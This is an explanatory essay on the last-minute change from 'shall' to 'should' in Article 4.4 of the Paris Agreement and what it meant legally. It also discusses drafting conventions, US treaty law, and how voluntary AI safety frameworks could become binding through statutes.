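# "Shall" and "should": the Paris Agreement's one-word dispute and the binding force of AI safety commitments

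## What makes a sentence in an agreement legally binding?

The Paris Agreement is an international treaty on climate change, which governments adopted on 12 December 2015 at a United Nations conference outside Paris. Each country that joins sets its own climate plan, or nationally determined contribution (NDC), and reports on its progress. One sentence in Article 4 deals with the richer countries, and on the last day of the conference it existed in two versions:

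| Final draft | Adopted text |
|---|---|
| "Developed country Parties **shall** continue taking the lead …" | "Developed country Parties **should** continue taking the lead …" |

The two versions were otherwise identical, and both called on developed countries to take the lead by setting "economy-wide absolute emission reduction targets", meaning limits on a country's total emissions rather than on one industry or on emissions per unit of output. With "shall", a developed country without such a target would breach the treaty. With "should", it would only be ignoring a recommendation, which might embarrass its diplomats but would not break the law. The United States could not accept "shall", and within hours the conference secretariat replaced it with "should" as a technical correction, which treated the change as fixing a clerical mistake rather than making a new decision. Rajamani, a law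 professor who worked in Paris with the secretariat's drafting team, writes in *The 2015 Paris Agreement* (2016) that the dispute nearly unravelled the deal.

Governments and AI companies have since used the same verbs in many documents about AI safety. Whether a company "shall", "will" or "should" test a model can decide whether anyone can hold it to the promise, though other factors also matter.

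### Legal form and legal character

A document's legal form is the type of document it is, such as a treaty, statute, contract or voluntary pledge. Each sentence in it also has a legal character, which is whether the sentence creates a legal duty. The two often don't match, as when a sentence in a treaty creates no legal duty.

A treaty binds its parties, who must perform it in good faith, but not every line in it is an obligation. Bodansky points out in *The Legal Character of the Paris Agreement* that treaties also contain recommendations, factual observations and statements of the parties' views. In Article 7.4 of the Paris Agreement, for instance, the parties recognise that the current need for adaptation to climate change is significant, which no government can comply with or violate. Rajamani calls such sentences "non-obligations" and finds them unusual in the operative articles of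 a treaty. The two earlier climate treaties have them only in their preambles.

Mandatory wording can also appear in a document that isn't legally binding. The Copenhagen Accord of 2009 was a political agreement, not a treaty, so Bodansky notes that its use of "shall" created no legal obligation. A company's pledge to test every model "without exception" would likewise not be legally binding unless a law on contracts, advertising or AI applied to it.

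A binding agreement also need not be enforceable. Anne-Marie Slaughter, a former president of the American Society of International Law, described the Paris Agreement as essentially a statement of good intentions, partly because it has no sanctions for non-compliance. Bodansky replies that a rule is law if it comes out of a recognised law-making process, whether or not it carries sanctions or any court can apply it. Bodansky concedes that it is hard to explain what "binding" then adds without going in a circle, and falls back on the philosopher H. L. A. Hart's view that a rule binds when the officials who apply it, and to some degree the wider community, treat compliance as required. Governments evidently thought being bound in this sense mattered, since they spent the final hours in Paris fighting over it.

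### Five things to check

Rajamani lists six elements that give a treaty provision its legal character. With small changes they work as five questions for any sentence, inside a treaty or outside one:

1. What kind of document is it, and where in the document does the sentence stand?
2. What is the main verb?
3. Who has to act?
4. How precise is the duty?
5. Who can act on a breach?

A document's title is a poor guide to whether it is a treaty. Negotiators chose "Paris Agreement" over "Paris Protocol" partly in deference to American sensitivities, but the choice made no legal difference, because a treaty's status depends on whether the states intended to bind themselves. The clauses on ratification, withdrawal and entry into force are better evidence of that intent, since they would serve no purpose in a mere declaration. The Paris Agreement, for example, needed acceptance by 55 states with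 55% of global emissions to enter into force. Within a treaty, a sentence in the preamble affects how the articles are interpreted but creates no duty by itself.

A sentence that uses "shall" binds nobody unless it gives someone a duty to act. Under Article 4.5 of the Paris Agreement, support "shall be provided" to developing countries, but the article does not name a provider. Rajamani observes that the money could come from international institutions or the private sector. The European Union's *Joint Practical Guide* (2015), the drafting manual shared by the Parliament, the Council and the Commission, shows how wording determines who has the duty. In a regulation, which applies directly, the drafter writes "Every company shall keep a register". In a directive, which each country turns into national law, the drafter writes "Member States shall ensure that every company keeps a register".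 Both sentences use "shall", but the directive puts the duty on governments, and the company's duty has to come from national law.

Negotiators often soften a duty by making it less precise. A qualifier such as "as appropriate" loosens the duty without changing the verb. Under Article 7.9, each party shall plan for adaptation "as appropriate", which leaves governments plenty of room to decide what is appropriate. A subtler way to soften a duty is to require effort instead of success. Under Article 4.2, parties shall pursue domestic measures "with the aim of achieving" the objectives of their climate plans. This is an obligation of conduct, a duty to act or try, so a country that tries and misses its target has not broken it. An obligation of result would require the country to hit the target. Bodansky distinguishes precision from legal force. A vague duty is still law, but it is hard to breach.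 The European Union's guide warns negotiators who settle a disagreement with ambiguous words that the EU's Court of Justice may interpret the provision restrictively, which is the opposite of what they wanted.

*The Many Misuses of Shall* (Kimble, 2022) opens with a 1982 case in which a Maryland appeals court had to decide what follows when someone ignores a "shall" in a procedural rule. The judges had no doubt that the rule's makers meant it to be obeyed, but they declined to treat dismissal of the case as the automatic consequence, since the rule named no sanction and the trial court had some discretion. Consequences can also follow where there is no legal duty. Bodansky cites a US statute that provides for trade sanctions against countries that undermine an international conservation programme, whether or not they have violated any law. Bodansky also cites the Helsinki Declaration of 1975,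 which was explicitly not a legal text. Its regular review conferences still drew international scrutiny to human rights in the Soviet bloc and gave local activists a focus for their campaigns.

### What the verbs mean, and to whom

Drafters in different fields follow different conventions for the same five verbs. Two of these come from engineering. The ISO/IEC Directives are the drafting rules of the main international standards bodies. *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (Bradner, 1997), better known as RFC 2119, defines the verbs for the internet's technical specifications.

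| Verb | Treaties | EU legislation | US statutes | ISO/IEC standards | RFC 2119 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| shall | legal duty | legal duty, in the articles | legal duty | requirement of the standard | absolute requirement |
| must | legal duty, but uncommon | same meaning as "shall" | legal duty | constraint from outside the standard, such as a law | same as "shall" |
| will | promise or expectation | best avoided | no fixed role | no fixed role | no definition |
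| should | recommendation | no duty | recommendation | recommendation | the default, unless there is a valid reason to depart |
| may | permission | permission | permission or discretion | permission | free choice |

The word "must" can confuse someone who moves between these fields. Bradner makes it a synonym of "shall". ISO drafters have to use "shall" for whatever a user has to do to conform, and "must" only for obligations that come from another source.

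The force of "should" varies more than the table can show. An engineer who departs from a SHOULD in an internet standard needs a valid reason and must first understand and weigh the full implications. A government has no legal duty to do the same before departing from a "should" in a treaty. EU drafters try to keep such sentences out of binding articles. The European Union's drafting guide gives the bad example of a regulation saying that public authorities "should" set an example by favouring eco-labelled products. That sentence expresses a desire and imposes no obligation, so it belongs in a recommendation or a communication. By that standard, the Paris sentence as adopted would not be in an article.

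Drafting guides disagree even about how to use "shall". The House Office of the Legislative Counsel, which drafts bills for members of the US House of Representatives, counts the use of "shall" and "may" among just three "important conventions" in its 2026 introduction to drafting. The Pennsylvania Code's *Mood*, a section of that state's drafting manual, reserves "shall" for requiring someone to do something, and calls it a "false imperative" when it merely states a legal result. On that view, "this procedure shall apply to exports" is a mistake because it doesn't require anyone to do anything, but the European Union's drafting guide recommends almost exactly that sentence.

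"Will" is the least settled of the five. Article 4.3 of the Paris Agreement says each country's next climate plan "will represent a progression" beyond its current one. Rajamani reads this as a strong but not mandatory promise to perform, and notes that the negotiators considered "shall" for this sentence and rejected it. Bodansky groups "will" with "acknowledge" and "recognize", as verbs that state goals and expectations. Neither treats the word itself as the source of a legal duty, but Rajamani gives it more force than Bodansky does.

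Bradner warns that the force of these words depends on the requirement level of the document they appear in, a caution that would be equally useful to lawyers. A MUST in an optional standard constrains only those who have chosen to follow it.

### A missing "shall" in the Supreme Court

Although "shall" signals a duty, a sentence without it can still create one. The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) may at first seem to suggest otherwise.

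Mexico took the cases of José Ernesto Medellín and 50 other Mexican nationals to the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, because American authorities had not told them of their right to contact their consulate. The ICJ ruled that the United States had to review and reconsider their convictions and sentences, even where state rules barred claims raised too late. The Texas courts refused. Medellín argued that the ICJ's judgment was binding law in Texas because, under Article 94 of the UN Charter, each member "undertakes to comply" with the ICJ's decision in any case to which it is a party.

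The majority rejected this, holding that Article 94 "is not a directive to domestic courts". They pointed out that the article uses neither "shall" nor "must" for the duty to comply, and they found nothing in its wording to suggest that the Senate, in ratifying the Charter, meant to give ICJ decisions immediate effect in American courts. They accepted the US government's view that "undertakes to comply" is a commitment to future action by the political branches.

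The justices were deciding whether the obligation to comply with the ICJ's judgment took effect inside American courts without an act of Congress, which is to say whether the treaty was self-executing. They did not hold that "undertakes" creates no duty. Four pages before this passage, they wrote that no one disputed that the judgment was an obligation of the United States under international law. The missing verb was also only one reason for the decision. Article 94 gives the aggrieved country one remedy, recourse to the UN Security Council, where the United States has a veto, and the majority thought that veto would be meaningless if any Texas judge had to enforce the ICJ's ruling directly.

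The same paragraph of the judgment also cites *Foster v. Neilson*, an 1829 decision which shows that the word "shall" is not always enough for a treaty to operate without legislation. The treaty in that case said that certain grants of land "shall be ratified and confirmed", but the Court held that it needed legislation before it could operate. The Court later overruled the decision on other grounds.

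Lawyers began arguing over the inference at once. In the comments on *A Quick Response to Marty* (2008), posted on the international-law blog Opinio Juris two days after the judgment, one reader saw a world of difference between "undertakes to comply" and "shall comply". Another, Tobias Thienel, replied that there is no difference in treaty drafting, and cited the European Convention on Human Rights, whose parties "undertake not to hinder" individuals in bringing complaints. Thienel's argument is the stronger one as a point of international law, and the Supreme Court's own concession about the ICJ judgment is consistent with it. The international duty still existed, but no court in Texas would enforce it, and the state executed Medellín in August 2008.

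### Frontier AI, and how an outside text becomes law

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) uses "frontier AI" for highly capable general-purpose systems that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. Many promises about such systems began outside the law. A pledge is a public safety commitment that companies make voluntarily, usually jointly and at a government's invitation, as several US developers did at the White House in July 2023. A safety framework is a document in which a developer publishes how it assesses and limits severe risks from its most capable models. Neither is a statute or a treaty, whichever verbs it uses.

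Schuett and colleagues compare two ways lawmakers could word requirements. A principle would state that "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", while a rule would state that developers "must" evaluate their systems for dangerous capabilities by a set protocol. Rules are easier to enforce but go out of date faster, so Schuett and colleagues advise lawmakers to mandate principles first, under close oversight, and to become more specific over time. They intend the principle to be a legal requirement, but their example uses "should", so a legislator who copied it into a statute unchanged might well enact a recommendation instead.

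Legislators can also give an outside document legal effect by referring to it in a statute, which lawyers call incorporation. The reference is static if it covers only the text as it stood on a certain date, and dynamic if it also covers later amendments.

Suppose a developer's framework contains the sentence "We will test every model before release", and a legislature enacts that a developer shall comply with its framework "as published on 1 January". The promise is now a legal duty. If the developer changes "will test" to "aim to test" in March, the duty stays the same, because the statute's reference is static, meaning that the January text still governs. If the statute had instead referred to the framework "as amended from time to time", the developer's edit would have reduced its legal duty to aiming to test.

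In EU legislation, references to other EU acts are dynamic unless the drafter states otherwise. For references to other texts, the European Union's guide advises drafters to state whether they are dynamic or static. It cautions that a dynamic reference allows the content of the law to change when the outside text changes, while a static one may need amending each time that happens.

In the Paris documents, part of a decision that would generally have no legal force becomes binding through the treaty. The conference adopted the decision along with the treaty. Under paragraph 25 of the decision, parties "shall submit" their future climate plans nine to twelve months before the relevant conference. Under paragraph 90, most parties "shall submit" certain reports at least every two years. Bodansky concludes that paragraph 25 is binding once the treaty is in force, but that paragraph 90, taken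 by itself, appears not to be. This is because Article 4.9 of the treaty requires parties to communicate their plans "in accordance with" the decision, and Bodansky finds no such link in Article 13, which covers the reports.

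## How did "should" become "shall" and then "should" again in Paris?

The verb in Article 4.4 changed twice in the last two days of the conference. The draft of 10 December had "should", the final draft of 12 December had "shall", and the text that governments adopted that evening had "should" again. The change back to "should" took place in a hall full of delegates and reporters, but the change to "shall" happened out of sight, and Todd Stern, the chief American climate negotiator, was still calling it a mystery days later.

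### Four texts in four days

The dispute over the verb grew out of a much older one about how differently a climate treaty should treat rich and poor countries, which negotiators call differentiation. The talks took place under the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), a 1992 treaty that puts the heavier duties on developed countries. Under its Article 4.2, each developed country "shall adopt national policies" to limit its emissions (quoted in Raman and Chiew, 2015, *Paris Agreement adopted after last minute ‘technical corrections’*, a report for the advocacy group Third World Network). The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 went further by setting binding targets for developed countries alone. Many developing countries wanted the Paris treaty to keep this division, but the United States wanted to get rid of it.

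At 15:00 on 9 December, Laurent Fabius, the French foreign minister and president of the conference, released the first version of the UNFCCC's *Draft Paris Outcome* (2015), which had two options for the sentence. The second version, released at 21:00 on 10 December, had only one. The final draft of 12 December is UNFCCC document L.9, and a corrected text, L.9/Rev.1, replaced it the same evening.

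| Text | Developed countries | Developing countries |
|---|---|---|
| 9 December, Option 1 | "**shall** undertake quantified economy-wide absolute emission reduction and limitation commitments/targets" | "**should** undertake diversified enhanced mitigation actions/efforts" |
| 9 December, Option 2 | "**should** continue to take the lead"; any country that already has an economy-wide target "**should** continue" to have one | like all parties, "**should** aim to do so over time" |
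| 10 December | as in Option 2 | as in Option 2, but in light of national circumstances and stages of development |
| 12 December, L.9 | "**shall** continue taking the lead by undertaking economy-wide absolute emission reduction targets" | "**should** continue enhancing their mitigation efforts"; "are encouraged to move over time" towards economy-wide targets |
| 12 December, L.9/Rev.1 | "**should** continue taking the lead by undertaking" the same targets | as in L.9 |

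Other wording also changed between 10 and 12 December. In the 10 December text, "take the lead" was in its own sentence, which didn't specify how a country was to lead. A separate sentence on targets covered any country, rich or poor, that had already announced an economy-wide one. L.9 joined the two with "by undertaking", so leading now meant having a particular kind of target, and only developed countries were to have it. The wording for developing countries also softened, from "should aim" to "are encouraged to move".

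L.9 was therefore better for the developing countries in three ways, and the correction reversed only one of them. It changed "shall" back to "should", as the Americans wanted, but kept "by undertaking" and the softer second sentence. The adopted first sentence is only a recommendation, but it is more specific than the one in the 10 December draft.

Somebody had plainly rewritten the whole paragraph using material from both earlier options. The phrase about continuing to take the lead comes from Option 2. The contrast between "shall" for developed countries and "should" for developing ones comes from Option 1, as does the reference to enhanced mitigation efforts. Another verb in the article also changed. In the 10 December text, each country's next climate plan "should" represent a progression beyond its last one. In L.9 it "will", and the Americans did not treat that change as a clerical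 error.

The rewriting must have happened between Thursday night and Saturday morning. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 29 November* (2015), a daily record of UN environmental talks, two groups of negotiators worked in parallel through Thursday night, and delegations spent Friday in private consultations on differentiation, finance and the deal's overall ambition. In *Administration Officials Reflect on Paris Agreement* (Harvey, 2015), Stern says the Americans had worked on this paragraph "very carefully" and "in concert with the French".

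### Saturday afternoon

The Comité de Paris, which included all the countries and handled the second week's negotiations, met at 11:30 on 12 December. Fabius told delegates that the final text was still being translated into the UN's other languages and would be ready at 13:30. The French president, François Hollande, and the UN Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, urged everyone to accept it. Raman and Chiew note that the hall broke into loud applause, although no delegation had yet seen the text. Fabius asked delegates to read it and come back at 15:45.

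Delegates queued for paper copies. Friedman (2015), in *How the world solved the ‘shall’ crisis*, reports that the word was on page 21, line 36. Stern later claimed to have been the one who spotted it. John Kerry, the US Secretary of State, telephoned Fabius. The news site Central Maine reports that the agreement was adopted less than four hours after that call, so Kerry must have rung at about 15:30 or later, around when Fabius had meant to restart the meeting. Lederman (2015), in *The constitutionally critical, last-minute correction to the Paris climate change accord*, quotes Kerry recounting his ultimatum at a press briefing that night: "We cannot do this and we will not do this." Unless the word changed, President Obama could not support the agreement, because a binding "shall" would probably have meant asking a hostile Congress for approval.

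Fabius apparently didn't need much persuading about the word, but it was hard to change it without letting everyone else change something too. Lederman writes that the French reportedly warned Kerry that the deal might fall apart if the Americans reopened the document, since India and others also wanted last-minute changes. Friedman adds that African countries were asking for special recognition of their continent's vulnerability, and that Nicaragua was unhappy with everything. Stern's concern was that a country asked to let the Americans fix their word, whether or not it was a mistake, could ask what it would get in return, which he said "would have unraveled the whole thing", according to The Hill's *Negotiator*.

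Delegates were back in the hall by 17:30, and the Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that Fabius reopened the committee then. Raman and Chiew say the meeting didn't really begin until 19:15. King (2015), who covered the talks for the news site Climate Home, describes some of what happened in between. The organisers switched off the screens that were showing the hall to thousands of people outside. Small huddles formed and grew to 20 or 30 people. Kerry spoke to the Chinese delegation, then the Indian, then the Brazilian, while French and UN officials went from one delegation to the next explaining that there had been a mistake.

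The Like-Minded Developing Countries, a group that included India and several oil producers and wanted a strict division between rich and poor countries, were the hardest to convince. Their spokesman, Gurdial Singh Nijar of Malaysia, told Raman and Chiew that the European Union had asked the group to accept "should" because the US Congress would not pass "shall". Nijar replied that the Americans should raise their problem from the floor, where everyone could help solve it. The Americans and the French were trying to avoid such an open discussion.

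Friedman saw two huddles on the floor that seem to have settled the dispute. In one, senior negotiators from Venezuela and China talked while Europeans crowded in at the edges. In the other, near the stage, Kerry stood with Xie Zhenhua, the head of China's delegation, and with Stern, Fabius and the French climate ambassador, Laurence Tubiana. A senior EU official told King that the Chinese had stepped in and resolved it, and a State Department official agreed. None of these reports includes what Xie said to the other developing countries.

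Shortly after 19:00 Fabius moved to the list of corrections. Jimena Nieto Carrasco of Colombia spoke first, for the group of government lawyers and linguists who had checked the text. The group wanted acronyms spelled out and translations matched to the Kyoto Protocol where the English was the same. Richard Kinley, the deputy head of the UNFCCC secretariat, then listed further technical corrections. (Friedman writes that a female clerk read the list, and may have confused Kinley with Nieto Carrasco.) The change to Article 4.4 went by so fast that few people in the hall noticed. Harvey, summarizing Stern's account, places it in a "laundry list" with commas that needed adding or removing.

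The committee agreed to send the corrected text to the full conference and closed at 19:25. The conference opened in the same minute and adopted the treaty at 19:26, although the introduction to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's report gives the time as 19:29. Fabius forgot to bang the gavel until after the applause. Friedman times the gavel at 19:26, which is evidence against this delay explaining the three-minute difference.

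Nijar describes Nicaragua's delegation raising its flag and shouting to be heard as the gavel came down. Its minister, Paul Oquist, complained afterwards that Fabius had ignored the flag. He said Nicaragua had wanted to explain why it could not support the consensus, but denied any intention to block the agreement. Nicaragua's complaints were about a global carbon budget, compensation for climate damage and a paragraph that ruled out liability for it, and Oquist's recorded remarks don't mention Article 4.4. Fabius replied that the report of the meeting would include the statement. In a profile of Fabius, King (2015) asked whether he had looked for objections before bringing down the gavel. The economist Nicholas Stern, who was advising Fabius, compared the episode to Admiral Nelson "putting a telescope to his blind eye".

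### Was it a mistake?

That evening, King heard from a British official that "shall" was a typo, from a UN staff member that it was a mistake, and from a senior State Department official that it was a "technical error". French and UN officials went round the hall saying that a tired "legal scrubber", someone who checks a text for legal consistency, had put the word in during the early hours.

Some who heard this didn't believe it. Tosi Mpanu Mpanu, the lead envoy of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, told King that "frankly speaking, nobody's buying that". Nijar compared it to the apologies that follow a drone attack, and insisted that negotiators had discussed the wording late the night before. India's chief negotiator laughed and told King to ask the secretariat and Kerry. Mpanu Mpanu still praised the way Fabius had run the talks, in which there were "no surprises".

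Wewerinke-Singh and Doebbler (2016), in *The Paris Agreement*, repeat another account from The Guardian, in which US government lawyers approved the text themselves and were horrified to discover "shall" in it afterwards. In both accounts the US side found a word it hadn't meant to accept, but they differ on whether anyone had shown it to the Americans first. Stern's account is that the agreed word was "should".

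The best-known argument for a mistake wrongly assumes that "shall" was new in L.9. Stern told Friedman that the word "had never been in play at all", and Harvey's article says it had never appeared in any earlier version. But three days earlier, Option 1 had said that developed countries "shall undertake" economy-wide targets, which is very nearly the duty that L.9 would have created. Option 1 had disappeared by the next evening, though, and neither option had ever attached "shall" to taking the lead, which is perhaps what Stern meant. Kerry's claim that every previous text "had a different wording" is literally true but doesn't prove much, because L.9 had reworded the entire paragraph.

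A better argument is that the French had no good reason to do it on purpose. Werksman (2020), in *Remarks on the International Legal Character of the Paris Agreement*, recalls that Kerry had said publicly in November that there would be no legally binding reduction targets like Kyoto's. The remark caused a small row with Fabius in the press, so he certainly knew the American position. Inserting "shall" deliberately would have risked the whole treaty on the Americans either missing the word or accepting it. Werksman, who was a lead negotiator for the European Union, writes that the word surprised many, and that the French Presidency took responsibility for what it called a clerical "error". The quotation marks are Werksman's, whereas Bodansky uses none and treats the episode as an error in a provision that was meant to be non-binding.

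The timetable also makes a careless mistake plausible. Fabius had wanted the text finished early enough for the legal review group to deal with it before Friday. The group met on Thursday and again on Saturday, but the paragraph as it stood in L.9 was not in the draft released on Thursday night, so the group can't have had long to review it. Many genuine errors got through. UNFCCC's *Editorial corrections to the text of the Paris Agreement* lists the corrections the secretariat made after the treaty was adopted, including changing "Article 9, 10 and 11" to "Articles 9, 10 and 11" and adding a missing "in" to "provided for in paragraph 2". Even L.9/Rev.1 has the old document number at the top of two of its pages.

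But those are all mistakes that tired people make when typing. Writing "shall" for "should" in a sentence that reads well is a different sort of slip. A scrubber might have changed the word to match many of the neighbouring paragraphs of Article 4, but it would then be odd to leave "should" in the next sentence, about developing countries. The result looks like someone's attempt at a compromise, with the language of Option 2 and the legal contrast of Option 1.

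According to Nijar, French officials met the Like-Minded group on Saturday morning, before the text came out, and read Article 4.4 aloud, with "shall" in it, as one of the places where they had taken account of the group's concerns. The group, which cared a great deal about the word, found the paragraph "a little convoluted" but accepted it. This is Nijar's most useful evidence. If it is right, "shall" was in the French text some hours before anyone distributed it, which makes a last-minute printing error very unlikely. It doesn't show that Fabius had decided on "shall", because an official can read out a wrong word without noticing. It also doesn't establish what Nijar told King, that the word "was negotiated to the end", because the group only heard the text and agreed to it.

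Everyone quoted here had something to gain. Nijar's group wanted "shall" and had just lost it. The American, French and UN officials needed the word to be an error, because they could remove only an error without a debate. Central Maine reports that American and French officials decided "together" that the change had been accidental, which let them treat it as an ordinary typographical error. Because they needed that conclusion, their agreement is weak evidence that the change was an accident.

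Stern's later remarks are the most candid on the American side, and they don't quite support the clerical error story, which he had insisted on most firmly. At a public event the following Tuesday, he joked that a gremlin had got into the French computers, then said that someone on the French side or in the secretariat had decided to make the change, because "you don't autocorrect from should to shall". Both accounts can be true if "mistake" means that a drafter wrote "shall" without the authority to do so, or without knowing what Fabius had settled with the Americans.

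That is probably the best reading of the evidence as a whole. The French are unlikely to have meant to present the Americans with a "shall", but "typo" is a poor description of how the word got into the text. The Like-Minded group had good reason to think the offer was genuine.

The translations could help show when "shall" entered the text. If the French, Spanish and other versions of L.9 used a verb of obligation for developed countries, "shall" was already in the English text when it went to the translators. If they used the equivalent of "should", someone changed the English later. King, Friedman, and Raman and Chiew don't mention what the other versions said. Stern returned to the subject in a 2024 memoir. The Earth.org review *Landing the Paris Climate Agreement by Todd Stern* notes that the book spends four pages on "shall" and "should", but the review doesn't name anyone responsible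 for the change.

### What was technical about the correction?

An honest mistake in the wording would not by itself make replacing the word a technical correction. The other differences between L.9 and L.9/Rev.1 give an idea of what a technical correction normally is. One adds a comma to Article 4.2, and another supplies the number in a cross-reference that had read "paragraph below". Neither these differences nor the later editorial corrections changed what a country has to do, but the change to Article 4.4 did. Wewerinke-Singh, who advised Vanuatu at the Paris talks, and Doebbler, who took part for a non-governmental organisation, call it a "very substantive change". They write that if it was not an honest technical revision, it was a serious abuse of the negotiating process.

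They go too far when they say that Fabius turned a legally binding obligation into an aspiration by "mere fiat". L.9 was a proposal and bound nobody. The secretariat read out the change before the vote, the committee agreed to forward the text as corrected, and the conference adopted that text with no recorded objection. Formally, the governments accepted "should". The change is also unlikely to have surprised Nijar's group, because the Europeans had already asked it about the word. The group could have objected when the secretariat read the list, but it didn't. Raman and Chiew attribute the silence to the jubilant mood in the hall.

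A fairer complaint is that putting the change on a list of corrections left the burden of objecting to whoever wanted to keep "shall". If the Americans had asked for an amendment, they would have had to defend it in front of everyone, and any country could have asked for a concession in return. Instead, a delegation that wanted to keep "shall" would have had to interrupt a president who was about to announce a historic agreement, and Nicaragua's experience a few minutes later suggests that this would not have worked. Michael Jacobs, a former adviser to the British prime minister Gordon Brown, told King he thought the other countries went along because Fabius had earned their trust. They believed his explanation, Jacobs said, or at least didn't want to upset him by rejecting it.

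Correcting a slip restores what the author meant to write, but the Like-Minded countries had only the text to go by. By Nijar's account, they accepted the package partly because of this sentence, so for them the correction changed the terms of a deal they had already made. Nijar called the word a "super red line". "The U.S. gets what it wants," he told Friedman on his way out of the hall.

### Errors in the retelling

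Several accounts of the episode contain mistakes. The most misleading is in Central Maine's otherwise useful and detailed report, which places the word in a section that "spelled out financial obligations". The word is in Article 4.4, which is about emission targets and doesn't mention money. The finance provisions are in Article 9, under which developed countries "shall provide financial resources" to developing ones. That "shall" stayed in the treaty, and the United States accepted it.

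According to the same report, the corrections were read just after 18:00 and the agreement was adopted ninety minutes later. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin, Friedman, and Raman and Chiew all describe a long wait, followed by the reading and the adoption within a few minutes. Stern's "90 minutes", which also appears in Harvard Law School's *Architect of the Breakthrough*, was the time the diplomats spent talking before the corrections were read.

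The drafters changed "should" to "shall", and the Americans had it changed back. With two changes, it is easy to get the direction wrong, as any account does in which Kerry demanded "shall".

The dispute was over the legal character of one sentence. The agreement was a treaty with either word, and dozens of its other sentences contain "shall". Other reports exaggerate the legal stakes. The Hill's article says the Americans wanted "should" to keep the deal from being legally binding, and the Earth.org review says that "shall" would have made the agreement a treaty.

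## Why did the United States refuse "shall", and what would it have required?

The United States was willing to join a binding climate treaty. In a speech at Yale in October 2014, Stern proposed legally requiring each country to submit a schedule for cutting its emissions and to report on it, though the content of the schedule "would not be legally binding at an international level". *Cracking the American Climate Negotiators' Hidden Code* (Wirth, 2016) quotes the speech and finds that the Americans still held this position when they arrived in Paris. The "shall" in Article 4.4 would have made one part of that content, the type of target, compulsory.

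Werksman gives two reasons for the American objection. A binding duty to set emission targets might have needed the approval of a hostile Senate, and it would have bound developed countries while giving China only a recommendation. Wirth knows of no public document in which the delegation explained its legal reasoning, so lawyers have had to reconstruct it from the agreement's text and American law.

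### Treaties and executive agreements

American lawyers usually keep the word "treaty" for agreements that go through Article II of the US Constitution, under which two-thirds of the senators present must consent before the president can ratify. Any other treaty in the international sense is an executive agreement. It binds the United States to other countries just as firmly, but the president needs some other authority for it at home. As Bodansky (2015), in *Legal Options for U.S. Acceptance of a New Climate Change Agreement*, explained seven months before the conference, that authority can come from:

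- Congress, if both houses approve the agreement by ordinary majorities, before or after the negotiations;
- an earlier treaty, if the new agreement only carries out what the Senate has already accepted;
- the president's own constitutional powers, preferably backed by existing laws that are enough to implement the agreement.

About 95% of the international agreements the United States has joined are executive agreements. The North American Free Trade Agreement, for example, passed the Senate by 61 votes to 38, which was enough for ordinary legislation but not for an Article II treaty.

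Obama could not count on Congress for either kind of vote. Republicans controlled both houses, and the Senate had recently failed to approve even the UN disabilities convention, a treaty modelled on American law. In 1997 the Senate had voted 95–0 for the Byrd–Hagel resolution, which opposed any climate agreement that required cuts from developed countries but not from developing ones, or that would seriously harm the American economy. President Clinton signed the Kyoto Protocol anyway, but never sent it to the Senate.

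The Americans therefore needed a text that Obama could accept alone. Werksman recalls that the negotiators gradually worked out a test with three parts. The agreement had to fall within the president's general powers over foreign policy. It could not commit the United States to more than was needed to implement the 1992 climate convention. And the president had to be able to carry it out with powers Congress had already granted.

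### Why Obama could accept the rest

Most of the Paris duties passed this test fairly easily. Communicating with foreign governments is a core presidential power, and Bodansky wrote in 2015 that submitting a climate plan and reporting on it would arguably count as communication.

The 1992 convention helped even more. The Senate had consented to it less than five months after governments adopted it. It already obliged the United States to run national programmes to limit emissions, publish inventories of its greenhouse gases and report to the other parties. A new agreement that only elaborated these duties would arguably fall within the Senate's original consent.

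The connection is visible in two places in the Paris text. The duty in Article 4.2 to "pursue domestic mitigation measures" repeats one from the convention, as Bodansky points out in his 2016 article on the treaty's legal character. Article 9.1 describes the money that developed countries "shall" provide as a "continuation of their existing obligations under the Convention". Because the duty to provide money already existed, the United States could accept "shall" for money, which one might expect to be the harder promise, while refusing it for targets.

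Existing laws covered much of the rest. In 2013 the president had accepted a detailed global convention on mercury without asking Congress, because American law already provided the necessary powers. Congress did not object. For greenhouse gases, the main source of power was the Clean Air Act. The Supreme Court had held in 2007 that the act allows the Environmental Protection Agency to regulate them.

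An economy-wide target was harder to fit into this scheme. In its climate plan, the United States promised to cut emissions to 26–28% below their 2005 level by 2025. Wirth explains that officials added up separate measures on cars, power plants and other sources to reach this number, each with its own basis in law. No statute gave the president the power to impose a single limit on the whole economy, and the states may have authority over some sectors. The 1992 convention did not provide a legal basis either, since its goal for developed countries, a return to 1990 emissions by 2000, was not binding.

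When the Senate was considering the convention in 1992, it asked the George H. W. Bush administration what would happen to a later protocol with targets and timetables. The administration replied that "we would expect such a protocol to be submitted to the Senate". The reply did not bind later presidents, but Obama's opponents could have quoted it.

### Would "shall" really have needed the Senate's approval?

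Several lawyers thought "shall" might not have required the Senate's consent. Before the conference, Wirth (2015) argued that, depending on the agreement's form, the president could accept binding commitments to reduce emissions without the Senate's consent or new legislation. In the 2016 article, Wirth sees "some—and perhaps considerable—room" to argue that the American reading of Article 4.4 was too cautious. With "shall", Article 4.4 would have required targets, but the targets would not necessarily have been legally binding.

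An analysis by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, similarly argued before Paris that a binding duty to announce a target, without a duty to achieve it, would not be onerous enough to require the Senate's consent. The United States might already have met such a duty, because the White House had announced its target.

Bodansky's two analyses are hard to reconcile on this point. In 2015 Bodansky wrote that an agreement could require every climate plan to include an emissions target and still be procedural, if it did not oblige anyone to implement or achieve the plan. The president could accept a procedural agreement on his own authority. But in 2016 Bodansky listed a binding Article 4.4 among the provisions that "arguably would have exceeded the President's authority". Both analyses can be right only if "undertaking" a target means more than writing one down.

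"Shall" might have required the United States to meet its emissions target. When a state undertakes to do something, it usually promises to do it, as Thienel argued about the UN Charter in the *Medellín* debate. If undertaking a target means promising to meet it, "shall" would have created an obligation of result, which the Senate had asked about in 1992.

However, given the rest of the sentence, the narrower reading, in which the duty is only to have a target, is probably better. Developed countries were to "continue" taking the lead by undertaking targets, and they had been doing so since 2010 under the Cancún Agreements, a set of conference decisions with no legal force. Rajamani uses the same verb for those targets, which developed countries "had undertaken under the Cancun Agreements". If a country can undertake a target in a non-binding document, the verb alone does not make the target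 a legal duty.

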